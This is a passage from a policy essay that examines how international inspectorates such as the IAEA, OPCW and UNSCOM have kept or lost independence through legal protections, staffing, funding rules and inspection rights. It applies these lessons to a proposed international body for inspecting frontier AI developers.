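Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA from 1997, had similar legal protection and kept his job after a public disagreement with the United States. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no organised effort to restart it.

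The United States then opposed a third term for ElBaradei. It argued that heads of UN organisations should serve no more than two, though his predecessors at the IAEA, Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, had served 20 and 16 years. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had intercepted dozens of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and were searching them for material to use against him. The United States failed to find a rival candidate with enough support, and in June 2005 it dropped its objection. The IAEA's board then reappointed him without a vote. He and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

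The legal rules do not explain why ElBaradei survived and Bustani did not, since both had four-year terms and were barred from taking outside instructions. By the time ElBaradei's reappointment came up, his findings on Iraq had turned out to be right, and European governments wanted him in place for their negotiations with Iran. In Bustani's case, 43 governments abstained. Removing a director-general in mid-term also differs from preventing a renewal, but the attitude of the other members probably mattered more.

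ElBaradei's case is good evidence that a secretariat can publish findings its most powerful member dislikes, but not that the member will heed them, since the invasion went ahead anyway.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq and national intelligence

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Most of its experts were on loan from governments, which usually paid their salaries. UNSCOM also depended on governments for intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. This help was valuable because Iraq was hiding much of what the inspectors were looking for. In July 1995, under pressure from the inspectors, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. It admitted that too after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected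 in August.

But the arrangement also gave intelligence agencies a way into Iraq. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications, and unnamed officials confirmed it. Richard Butler, the Australian who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. The inspectors had already left Iraq shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

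Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, partly to obstruct them. The reports made that accusation believable to governments that had dismissed it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution made the new inspectors UN employees subject to Article 100, and the UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue.

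Hans Blix, who led the replacement, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade information for it. He later said that only three of the tips his inspectors followed had led to any find, and none to a weapon of mass destruction. Employing the staff directly did not remove the need for intelligence, but it made it easier to control which way information flowed.

AI inspectors would face the same problem if they had to look for secret data centres, because the best leads would come from American, Chinese or other intelligence agencies. They could adopt Blix's rule and also record the source of each lead, so that members could later check whether one government had been choosing their targets.

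### The dispute over Douma

The Douma case began with a disagreement among the staff. On 7 April 2018 a suspected chemical attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, then a rebel-held Syrian town. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

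Two inspectors disagreed with how the OPCW had reached this conclusion. In May 2019 someone leaked an engineering assessment in which one of them, Ian Henderson, argued that the two gas cylinders at the scene were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have pointed towards a staged attack. In an email leaked later, another inspector complained that managers' edits to an interim report were misleading.

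The OPCW's leaders ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 it found that both men had broken confidentiality rules, that Henderson had not belonged to the mission, and that the other inspector had left the OPCW before the mission did most of its work. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report. Russia continued to promote the inspectors' account, and in October 2020 it invited Bustani to speak about the matter at the Security Council. Only three of the Council's 15 members voted to hear him, with six against and six abstaining.

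A separate OPCW team had meanwhile started to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, under a mandate that members approved by 82 votes to 24 in June 2018. In January 2023 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people the team could name. It also examined the theory that the attack was staged and found that the evidence did not support it.

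The 2023 finding makes the official account considerably more convincing than the dissenting one, but it leaves open whether managers handled the disagreement properly four years earlier. The inquiry examined the leaks and could not serve as a scientific review. If the OPCW had published a short dissenting note with its report and answered it point by point, Russia would have had less to exploit. Governments could still have misused such a note, but the leaked documents were worse for the OPCW because they looked like something it had tried to hide.

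An AI inspectorate should expect such disputes often. Experts disagree about what a model can do and how much a test result proves, and inspectors would have fewer physical traces to examine than the team in Douma had. A procedure for recording dissent would protect staff from their own managers, which the ban on instructions from governments does not do.

### When the staff are the problem

The dangers described so far come mostly from governments, but they can also come from the organisation itself. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that many international organisations stray from the efficient purposes assumed by theories of why states create them. Scholars had mostly studied why states create these organisations and paid little attention to what the organisations did afterwards.

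Their argument builds on the work of the sociologist Max Weber. Officials have power because they hold legal authority, have expert knowledge, and decide questions of classification, such as who counts as a refugee. But these same qualities can also make a bureaucracy go wrong. Its staff may keep following a procedure that no longer serves its purpose, apply one model to very different countries, or make small exceptions to a rule until a large one seems normal.

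In a later book, Barnett and Finnemore examined the UN refugee agency's work with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh in the 1990s. Its officials had come to see sending refugees home as the best solution. They accepted a loose standard for what counted as a voluntary return, and helped many Rohingya go back to Burma, where the government was still persecuting them. The standard had changed within the organisation, so nobody had to pressure the staff into each decision.

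Organisations can also expand beyond their original task. Governments set up the International Monetary Fund in 1944 largely to support a system of fixed exchange rates. After that system collapsed in the early 1970s, the Fund's staff became more involved in how borrowing countries ran their budgets, banks and state-owned companies. Governments approved this, but often relied on the staff's own analysis when they did.

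An AI secretariat could go wrong in similar ways. Its inspectors might keep measuring the computing power used to train models because their manual requires it, even after developers have found other ways to improve performance. Its staff might treat every new AI product as a reason to expand their mandate. In both cases, unelected officials would be making decisions that affect large industries and are hard to reverse.

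Lall considers interference by governments the more serious threat. In his 54 institutions, performance had an average correlation of 0.54 with actual independence and almost none with formal independence. This is useful evidence against the idea that independent staff generally misuse their freedom. But the performance ratings came from donor governments, which may leave an institution alone because it already works well. Lall runs further statistical tests to address this, but concedes that they cannot fully establish causation. The sample also consists largely of institutions that deliver aid or services, where mistakes have different consequences than in arms inspection. An inspector's false accusation could help to start a war, whereas a vaccine fund's bad decision wastes money and may lead to deaths.

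Members can control a secretariat without giving its staff orders. They can set its mandate in advance, approve the budget that limits what the staff can attempt, and have outside auditors examine the spending. An AI treaty could, for example, require a vote before inspectors applied their rules to a new type of model. None of these controls gives a government the right to change a finding about itself. Members could still use the budget to punish a finding, which is a problem with how they pay.

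Audits would have been useful in Bustani's case. An independent auditor could have confirmed the American complaints about financial management, giving other members a proper reason to act, or found them wrong, depriving the United States of its main argument. But audits must have some independence. In 2005 an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found serious mismanagement and some corruption in the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq, which the UN's small internal audit office had been unable to prevent.

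Since the 1960s many organisations have also introduced evaluation offices, rules on public access to documents, and procedures for outsiders to complain about harm. Lall finds that organisations with these mechanisms tend to perform better. He argues that the mechanisms help staff to notice mistakes and make others more willing to accept the organisation's decisions. *Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations* suggests that greater accountability might also change the culture that produces the failures Barnett and Finnemore describe. An AI inspectorate could not publish everything, because its files would contain trade secrets and possibly dangerous technical details. It could still let a small group of cleared outside reviewers read the full reports.

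### How industries influence regulators

Companies can influence an organisation through its members as well as its staff. One example is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping. InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that business representatives sat in 31 per cent of national delegations at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee. The Marshall Islands has one of the world's largest ship registries, and staff of the American company that runs it have often been part of the country's delegation. The ban on instructions to IMO staff does not apply to these people, because they attend on behalf of governments.

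Critics blame this industry influence for the IMO's slow progress on greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 left emissions from international shipping to the IMO, which adopted its first strategy for cutting them only in 2018. Several governments' fears of higher transport costs also contributed to the delay, while some shipping companies wanted common global rules sooner.

More recently, a government did more than the shipping industry to stop emissions rules. In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for some of their emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, supported the plan. The United States threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that backed it. In October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone its adoption for a year.

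National delegations under an AI agreement could easily end up including company experts, because few foreign ministries employ anyone who has trained a frontier model. Excluding these experts would leave delegates poorly informed. A more practical rule would require governments to publish each delegate's employer and would bar company staff from votes and closed discussions of inspection results.

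Recruitment would be harder to regulate. Only a few companies train frontier models, so most people who know how a developer might hide a training run, or make a model look weaker in a test, have worked for one of them. The pool of recruits is small, and national institutes have already had to hire from these companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, appointed head of safety at the US institute in 2024, had also worked at OpenAI. Both had spent years on AI safety, and their careers are not evidence of bias.

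An inspector who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares or have friends in the team under inspection. The prospect of a future job there could influence the inspector even more. The OPCW normally limits employment to seven years, which brings in people with recent experience and makes it harder for staff to accumulate personal power. At an AI body with the same limit, many inspectors would return to work for companies they had inspected.

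The secretariat could require inspectors to sell their shares, stay away from cases involving a recent employer, and wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. The last rule would deter some good candidates unless the secretariat paid them during the wait. It could also train more of its own staff, recruiting them from universities, chip design or computer security. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, says it has trained every IAEA inspector since 1980, yet the agency still contradicted the United States over Iraq.

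Lall counts income from private donors as protection against governments, because it gives staff another source of money. An AI secretariat is an exception, because its obvious private donors would be the companies under inspection and their investors. Their money might help the staff resist a government while making them more dependent on the industry.

Company ties would also be national ties, since the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese. China would have reason to distrust a team of mostly former employees of American companies, even if they had all sold their shares. American officials would worry about Chinese inspectors because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist its intelligence services. It would help to mix nationalities and former employers on each team and have all members read the same data and sign the same report. Such a team needs people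 from outside both countries who understand the work well enough to disagree with the specialists, and for now there are few of them to hire.

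## Funding: who pays and what the payment buys

A government that is barred from giving inspectors orders can still stop funding them. Salaries are the largest cost of most secretariats, so a major contributor that dislikes a finding can force layoffs within a year without asking anyone to change the finding. The damage depends on the type of funding the organisation relies on and how much of it comes from a single source.

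### What each kind of payment controls

Assessed contributions give a single payer the least say. Members adopt the budget together, and a state that voted against an activity still owes its share of the cost. In November 2018, for example, OPCW members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included a new team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia had opposed the team but still owed part of its cost.

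Countries that pay a large share have more influence in practice than their single vote suggests. The UN General Assembly can adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority, with one vote per country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, but its budget committee usually waits for consensus. A government can also break the rules by paying late, in part or not at all.

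A donor that makes a voluntary contribution to a general fund can stop giving in any year, but the member-state bodies decide how to spend the money. A donor that earmarks its contribution can choose a programme and a country, ask for separate reports, and end the work by not renewing the grant. Other members have no grounds for complaint, because the donor has broken no rule.

A fee buys a service, such as handling a patent application. One customer usually has little influence, but staff whose salaries depend on fees have a reason to keep customers as a group satisfied.

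The political scientist Erin Graham (2015), in *Money and Multilateralism*, argues that funding rules are part of how an organisation is governed. Under mandatory funding, governments decide jointly what the staff will do. When donors can earmark their contributions, each in effect makes a separate contract with the secretariat, and the governing body controls less of the work. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), Graham traces the UN's shift towards earmarked funding, which required no amendment to the Charter. Governments loosened the rules on earmarking in the 1960s without much thought for collective control, and donors earmarked heavily only decades later.

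Donors can reply that earmarking brings in money they would not otherwise give, and that it lets willing governments pay for work that others would block. The IAEA's monitoring of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied heavily on such contributions. But donors then choose what to support. By January 2026 the Trump administration had pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*, while US dues to the UN remained unpaid. The pledge was more than two and a half times the annual US share of the UN's regular budget, so the dues cannot have gone unpaid for lack of money.

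### How the UN divides its bill

Many treaty bodies base their members' shares on the UN's scale of assessments, which the General Assembly sets for three years at a time. The current one, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. UN officials work out a country's share roughly as follows:

1. They average its gross national income over three and six years, in dollars.
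2. They subtract an allowance for foreign debt.
3. They give a discount if income per person is below the world average. The discount is 80 per cent of the shortfall, so a country with half the average income per person gets 40 per cent off.
4. They apply three limits: every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, and nobody pays more than 22 per cent.

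The United States pays the maximum share. China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in the last revision, to 20.004 per cent (The Japan Times, 2024). Japan pays the next largest share, 6.930 per cent, followed by Germany with 5.692 per cent. On this scale, the United States and China, the two governments most likely to accuse each other of breaking an AI agreement, would together pay 42 per cent of the cost of policing it.

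The ceiling saves the United States money, because its economy is about a quarter of the world's. It also limits how much the UN can lose when its largest payer stops paying. The ceiling is at its present level partly because the United States withheld money. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay $926 million in arrears on conditions that included a lower ceiling, and in December 2000 the Assembly cut it from 25 to 22 per cent. The American media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year.

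States with special powers can also pay a surcharge for them. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of the United Nations peacekeeping budget than of its regular budget. In 2025, the peacekeeping share was 26.2 per cent for the United States and 23.8 per cent for China, according to the United Nations.

The IAEA starts from the UN scale but charges its largest payer 25 per cent, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). It multiplies most other members' UN shares by about 0.96 so that the total comes to 100 per cent. It calculates the bill for safeguards separately, which for 2026 is €172.4 million of the €439.0 million that members owe. For decades it spared poorer members most of their share of the safeguards bill. It has been phasing out this relief since 2006, and 32 states still pay extra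 to make up the difference. An AI body could divide its bill in the same way, with all members paying for meetings and advice, and states that host frontier developers paying more of the cost of inspecting those developers.

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years (quoted in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General*, 2025). The Assembly can still let a member vote if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. In early February 2026 nine states had no vote, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Venezuela, one of the nine, had earlier owed nearly 16 years of contributions, according to ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva.

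This rule is hard on states that cannot pay, but it lets a rich government pay nothing for almost two years and then hand over just enough to keep its vote. The United States paid no UN dues in 2025, a UN spokesman confirmed, according to CGTN (2026). On 15 September 2026 it paid $725 million, which removed the immediate threat to its vote in 2027, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*. Even if it had lost that vote, it would have kept its veto in the Security Council. The OPCW has the same two-year rule. The CTBTO's members chose a stricter one, under which a state loses its vote if it has not paid in full within a year of receiving the bill.

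### What existing secretariats cost

| Organisation | Budget | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | $3.45 billion regular budget, 2026 | Assessed |
| IAEA | €442.1 million regular budget, 2026 | Assessed, with large voluntary funds on top |
| OPCW | About €82 million a year, 2024 | Assessed |
| CTBTO | About $130 million a year | Assessed |
| UN climate secretariat | €81.5 million core budget for 2026 and 2027 together | Assessed, with voluntary funds on top |
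| World Health Organization (WHO) | $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together | Mostly voluntary and earmarked |

Specialised inspection and monitoring are fairly cheap. The OPCW and the CTBTO each cost less a year than a large company may spend on one data centre, and assessed contributions cover most of that cost.

The IAEA is larger and depends more on donors. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts total planned resources for 2026 at €758.9 million. Members owe about 58 per cent of that as dues. The rest is €129.1 million for technical help to members and €187.6 million for other work for which the agency still had to find donors.

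Verification gets €171.4 million of the operating budget, or 39 per cent, and most of this does not depend on any one donor. But the agency also listed €33.5 million in safeguards running costs that its regular budget would not cover. Nuclear security, which means protecting material from theft and sabotage, relies much more on donors. The regular budget provides €7.3 million for it, and the agency needs another €43.0 million from donors.

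Voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the IAEA's revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries. These contributions fell by 5.1 per cent that year. The group warned that depending on them too much could harm the agency's effectiveness and independence. Developing countries have their own interest in the matter, since donors tend to favour security over the technical help these countries want. But the European Union, which has different priorities, made a similar complaint about nuclear security in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026).

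Members can also underfund an organisation while paying everything they owe. The IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 has zero nominal growth, meaning that it stays the same in euros even if prices rise. Its staff had asked for 3.8 per cent more each year to keep pace with costs. Without the increases, the agency will have €51.0 million less over the two years than it had proposed. The EU called repeated freezes unsustainable but accepted this one for the sake of consensus. When members decide budgets by consensus, a government that wants a weaker inspectorate can block any increase.

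The UN climate secretariat has a small assessed budget, which governments raised by 10 per cent in June 2025, and pays for much of its other work with donations. In January 2025, after Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, Michael Bloomberg's foundation promised to help cover the missing American dues. Private donors can fill such a gap faster than governments can, but much of the private money for an AI body would come from investors in the companies it inspects.

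WHO is the usual example of the risks of relying on donors. By 2022 dues provided only about 16 per cent of its money, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. If a country had a well-funded polio programme but too few emergency staff, WHO's managers had no right to move money between them. In May 2022 members agreed to raise their dues in steps to half of WHO's 2022–23 core budget, by 2031 at the latest. They approved increases of 20 per cent in 2023 and again in May 2025, four months after the United States announced that it would leave. So governments can reverse the shift that Graham describes, but WHO's members acted only after a pandemic and planned to take nearly a decade.

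### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget, according to NDTV. That was nearly 45 per cent of the year's total, compared with about 15 per cent a decade earlier. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

The United States caused most of the shortage. In February 2026 it paid about $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed (Reuters, 2026). By 30 April it owed $2.04 billion of the $2.80 billion that members owed to the regular budget, plus $2.25 billion for peacekeeping. The $725 million it paid in September was less than 15 per cent of its total debt, according to Reuters' *Guterres says he expects UN budget contribution from US very soon* (2026).

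China pays its dues to the UN regular budget in full, but late. It owed $429 million at the end of April and paid its full annual bill of $641.4 million on 1 September. For staff who need their salaries in the summer, late payment is little better than refusal to pay. In the spring of 2026 a senior UN official said that the cash for the regular budget would last only until the middle of August, the United Nations reported. Only 55 states, including India, had paid in full within the 30 days allowed, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). In October members still owed $1.46 billion in regular dues, more than 90 per cent of it owed by one member.

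The UN's accounting rules made the shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Suppose members owed $100 million, paid $80 million, and the staff cut spending to match. The UN had to count the missing $20 million as a saving and deduct it from members' later bills. UN officials expected to have to return about $1.3 billion in 2027. The General Assembly ended this practice in mid-2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. An AI treaty could avoid this problem at no cost by including one sentence in its financial rules.

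The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $270 million lower than for 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Because of the shortage, the UN abolished about 2,900 posts from January 2026, and more than 1,000 employees had already left or agreed to leave, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). Governments also cut the peacekeeping budget by 10 per cent. To save on cooling, Guterres kept the New York headquarters warmer over the summer than some of his staff wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. The UN's new scientific panel on AI depends on staff paid from the regular budget.

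The IAEA had a milder version of the problem. Members still owed €124.2 million in dues, equal to nearly a third of the agency's 2025 assessment, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. More than half of the members had yet to pay, including some of the largest contributors, the EU told the agency's board in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. Inspectors nevertheless spent as many days in the field in 2025 as in 2023. An inspectorate can apparently keep working for a while when dues arrive late, though perhaps by postponing equipment and training it will need later.

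The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. It had paid 22 per cent of the dues and was also one of the largest voluntary donors. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Higher dues from other members covered only part of the loss.

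In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the climate convention but not the IAEA or the OPCW. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because an administration that dislikes international bodies may still want inspectors who watch its rivals. However, the United States could remain a member of an organisation without paying its contributions.

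### A budget of $150 million

If an AI body cost $150 million a year, somewhat more than the CTBTO, and had the same members and scale of assessments as the UN, the United States would owe $33 million and China $30 million. The other members would owe a combined $87 million.

If the United States stayed a member but stopped paying, the other members would not owe more. The secretariat would have $117 million to spend and a claim on the United States for the remaining $33.0 million. At the IAEA, salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of the operating budget. At that rate the AI body would need $111 million for its employees, leaving $39 million for travel, computing, equipment and rent. The US shortfall would use up most of that. If China stopped paying as well, the shortfall would be $63.0 million. Even if the secretariat then cut everything except salaries and benefits, it would be $24 million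 short, more than a fifth of the payroll.

Suspending a member's vote once it owes two years of contributions would come too late to prevent layoffs at the secretariat. The United States would keep its vote until it owed $66 million, and the layoffs would have begun long before then.

If a state leaves altogether, the remaining members can divide its share among themselves. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity already divide the share that the United States, which never ratified it, would have paid. Algeria, for example, pays 0.087 per cent of the UN's budget but 0.113 per cent of the convention's, and no party's share can exceed 22 per cent (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025). The table applies the same method to the AI body, in millions of dollars a year.

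| Payer | All members pay | The US or China leaves | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.0 | 33.0, or 0 if it leaves | 0 |
| China | 30.0 | 33.0, or 0 if it leaves | 0 |
| Japan | 10.4 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| United Kingdom | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| France | 5.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| All others | 56.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

With the ceiling in place, the bills of Japan, Germany and the other members would rise by about a third if either the United States or China left. The one that stayed would pay 22 per cent, and the other members would have to cover 78 per cent instead of 58. Without a ceiling, China would owe $38.5 million after an American withdrawal, and the United States would owe $41.3 million after a Chinese one. Neither is likely to accept a larger bill when its rival leaves.

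Members of an AI body would need the United States and China much more for their consent to inspection than for their money. If both left, the others' bills would rise by 72 per cent. Japan would pay an extra $7.5 million a year, which is a small sum for a government of its size. The remaining members could therefore afford to keep the staff employed, if they agreed beforehand to do so, but inspectors would have few frontier developers left to visit.

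UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, lost 22 per cent of its dues, about $80 million a year, when the United States stopped paying in 2011. A US law required this after UNESCO's members admitted Palestine. UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and raised emergency donations. Losing its vote there in 2013 did not make the United States pay, and it left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO survived with a smaller programme, which is some evidence that an AI body could too.

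### Fees from the companies under inspection

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) hardly depends on its members' dues. It gets about 95 per cent of its income from fees, mostly from inventors and companies that use it to seek patents in many countries with one application. This gives its staff unusual freedom from governments. In 2012 members of the US Congress objected that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea. But the United States paid WIPO only a little over 1 million Swiss francs a year, so a threat to withhold the money put little pressure on the organization.

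The same case is a reason for caution, since members may want to restrain a secretariat that has made a bad decision. An AI body also could not copy WIPO's stable income, which comes from many thousands of customers who want patents. An AI inspectorate would have perhaps a dozen large customers, most of whom would rather not be inspected. If twelve developers shared the $150 million equally, each would pay $12.5 million a year. They could easily afford this, but each merger or closure would cut the staff's budget by 8 per cent.

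Drug regulators have more experience with income from fees. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new medicines, and in return it has accepted deadlines negotiated with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later (*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, 2008). Agency officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the companies gained influence over the pace of the work without bribing or threatening anyone. An AI body that charged for each evaluation could face the same pressure to work quickly before a major product launch.

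A fee is safer if governments set it by treaty, developers owe it whether or not their models pass, and staff cannot offer discounts. Companies might also offer an AI body free computing time or special access to their models. Such gifts would work like earmarked contributions, because a company could withdraw them after a bad result.

### Charging by tonnage or by computing power

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, charges governments mainly by the tonnage of the ships on their registers, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands pay more than most rich countries. This ties the charge to the activity the IMO regulates, and the tonnage is easy to check because every large ship has been measured. The income is fairly stable because the world's fleet changes slowly, although owners can move a ship to another register. Each member government has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

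An AI body could charge each country according to its installed computing power, which would seem fair but would make the body more dependent on one payer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the large AI computing clusters that could be identified, and China 15 per cent. On those figures, the United States would pay $112.5 million of the $150 million. A ceiling of 22 per cent would prevent this but would also remove most of the link between contributions and computing power. The formula would also rely on governments to report their data centres honestly, while giving them a financial reason to under-report.

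### A levy on investment or transactions

Technology companies now invest so much in AI that a tiny levy could pay for an inspectorate. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. A levy of 0.02 per cent on that spending would raise $145 million. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since increased their plans, so a slightly lower rate could raise the same amount.

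Income from the levy would vary widely. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, on which the levy would have raised only $82 million. If investment returned to that level, the secretariat would lose more than two-fifths of its levy income, possibly just as struggling developers were cutting their own safety work. The $725 billion also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out private developers and every company in China. The whole levy would fall on American companies, and Congress would be very unlikely to accept that.

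Who can withhold a levy on companies depends on who collects it. If companies pay the body directly, they can threaten to stop. If governments collect the levy as a tax and pass it on, a company cannot legally refuse, but a government can withhold the money, just as it can withhold its dues. Government collection is safer when several governments collect the levy, but it offers almost no protection when one collects nearly all of it.

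The UN has considered similar ideas for a different purpose, AI capacity-building. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and pay for basic computing, data and training in the countries with the least AI capacity. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $150 million a year this way would require transactions worth $300 billion at the higher rate or $1.5 trillion at the lower one.

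The report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That averages about $130 million a year, close to what an AI inspectorate would need. But governments such as France made the ticket charge compulsory for passengers, whereas the platforms would make the AI contribution voluntarily. A capacity fund can rely on voluntary contributions, because a poor year means fewer training courses, but an inspectorate could not, because it would inspect some of its donors.

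The report's other main model is the vaccine bond. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against them, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. An AI body has little use for money up front, since salaries fall due every year. The long pledges would be more useful, because a government that had signed one could not stop funding the staff after an unwelcome finding without defaulting on a debt. That would probably embarrass its finance ministry more than unpaid dues.

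### Reserves

The simplest protection against a missing payment is a cash reserve. Each UN member pays an advance into a Working Capital Fund, from which the staff can borrow while they wait for dues. Judging by the UN's list of advances for 2025, the fund holds $250 million, enough to run the regular budget for less than four weeks. This was too little to cover the roughly $2 billion that one member owed, and the UN began 2026 with no cash reserves. The IAEA's staff have proposed raising their fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, and EU members support the proposal.

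Reserves of that size help with late payment but not with a refusal to pay. For the AI body, one-twelfth of the budget would be $12.5 million, enough to replace the American contribution for about four and a half months. An endowment large enough to pay for everything would end the staff's dependence on annual payments. At a return of 4 per cent a year, it would have to hold $3.75 billion, more than the UN is seeking for its whole AI fund. It would also leave members with no financial means of restraining a badly run secretariat.

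A reserve of $66 million is a more realistic target. It would cover two years of unpaid American dues, so the staff could keep working until the United States lost its vote under a rule like Article 19. Members could build the reserve over five years for about $13 million a year, which would add 9 per cent to the normal budget. They would have to start before a dispute arose, because a government already unhappy with the inspectors would have little reason to contribute.

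## Inspection: who may look, where, and who decides

Inspectors need a legal right to enter sites as well as secure salaries, and the most important site may be one the government has never disclosed. An inspection treaty must specify which sites staff may visit, who can send them, and what happens if the host government refuses. The IAEA has dealt with these questions for more than sixty years, and governments have expanded its powers mainly after it failed to detect something.

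### What a state signs and declares

The IAEA inspects a state under that state's safeguards agreement. NPT parties without nuclear weapons have comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. These agreements are nearly identical because they follow a model text from the early 1970s.

The state then declares its nuclear facilities and describes each one's layout, the amount and form of its nuclear material, and the route the material takes through the plant. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, staff use this design information to divide a plant into accounting areas and choose where to measure. Under the original rule, a state could wait to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The current rule requires a first notice as soon as the government decides to build, which lets inspectors check the pipes before workers cover them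 with concrete. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the current rule.

The state also reports its opening stock of nuclear material and every later change, such as deliveries, shipments and losses. About once a year, the operator stops work and measures all the material in the plant.

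### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

IAEA staff then do a short sum for each accounting area:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships out 790 kg and has 104 kg left at the end. That leaves 100 + 800 − 790 − 104 = 6 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors can count fuel rods, so a missing one would be alarming. But when a plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, even an honest operator will rarely get exactly zero, because some of the plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong.

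The agency uses the "significant quantity" to judge whether a gap is serious. This is the approximate amount of material from which someone could possibly make one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. Critics consider 8 kg too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

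A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year shows the limits of this method. The IAEA's planning figure for measurement error at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel is about 1 per cent, which here is about 8 kg. That error is as large as the amount the inspectors want to detect.

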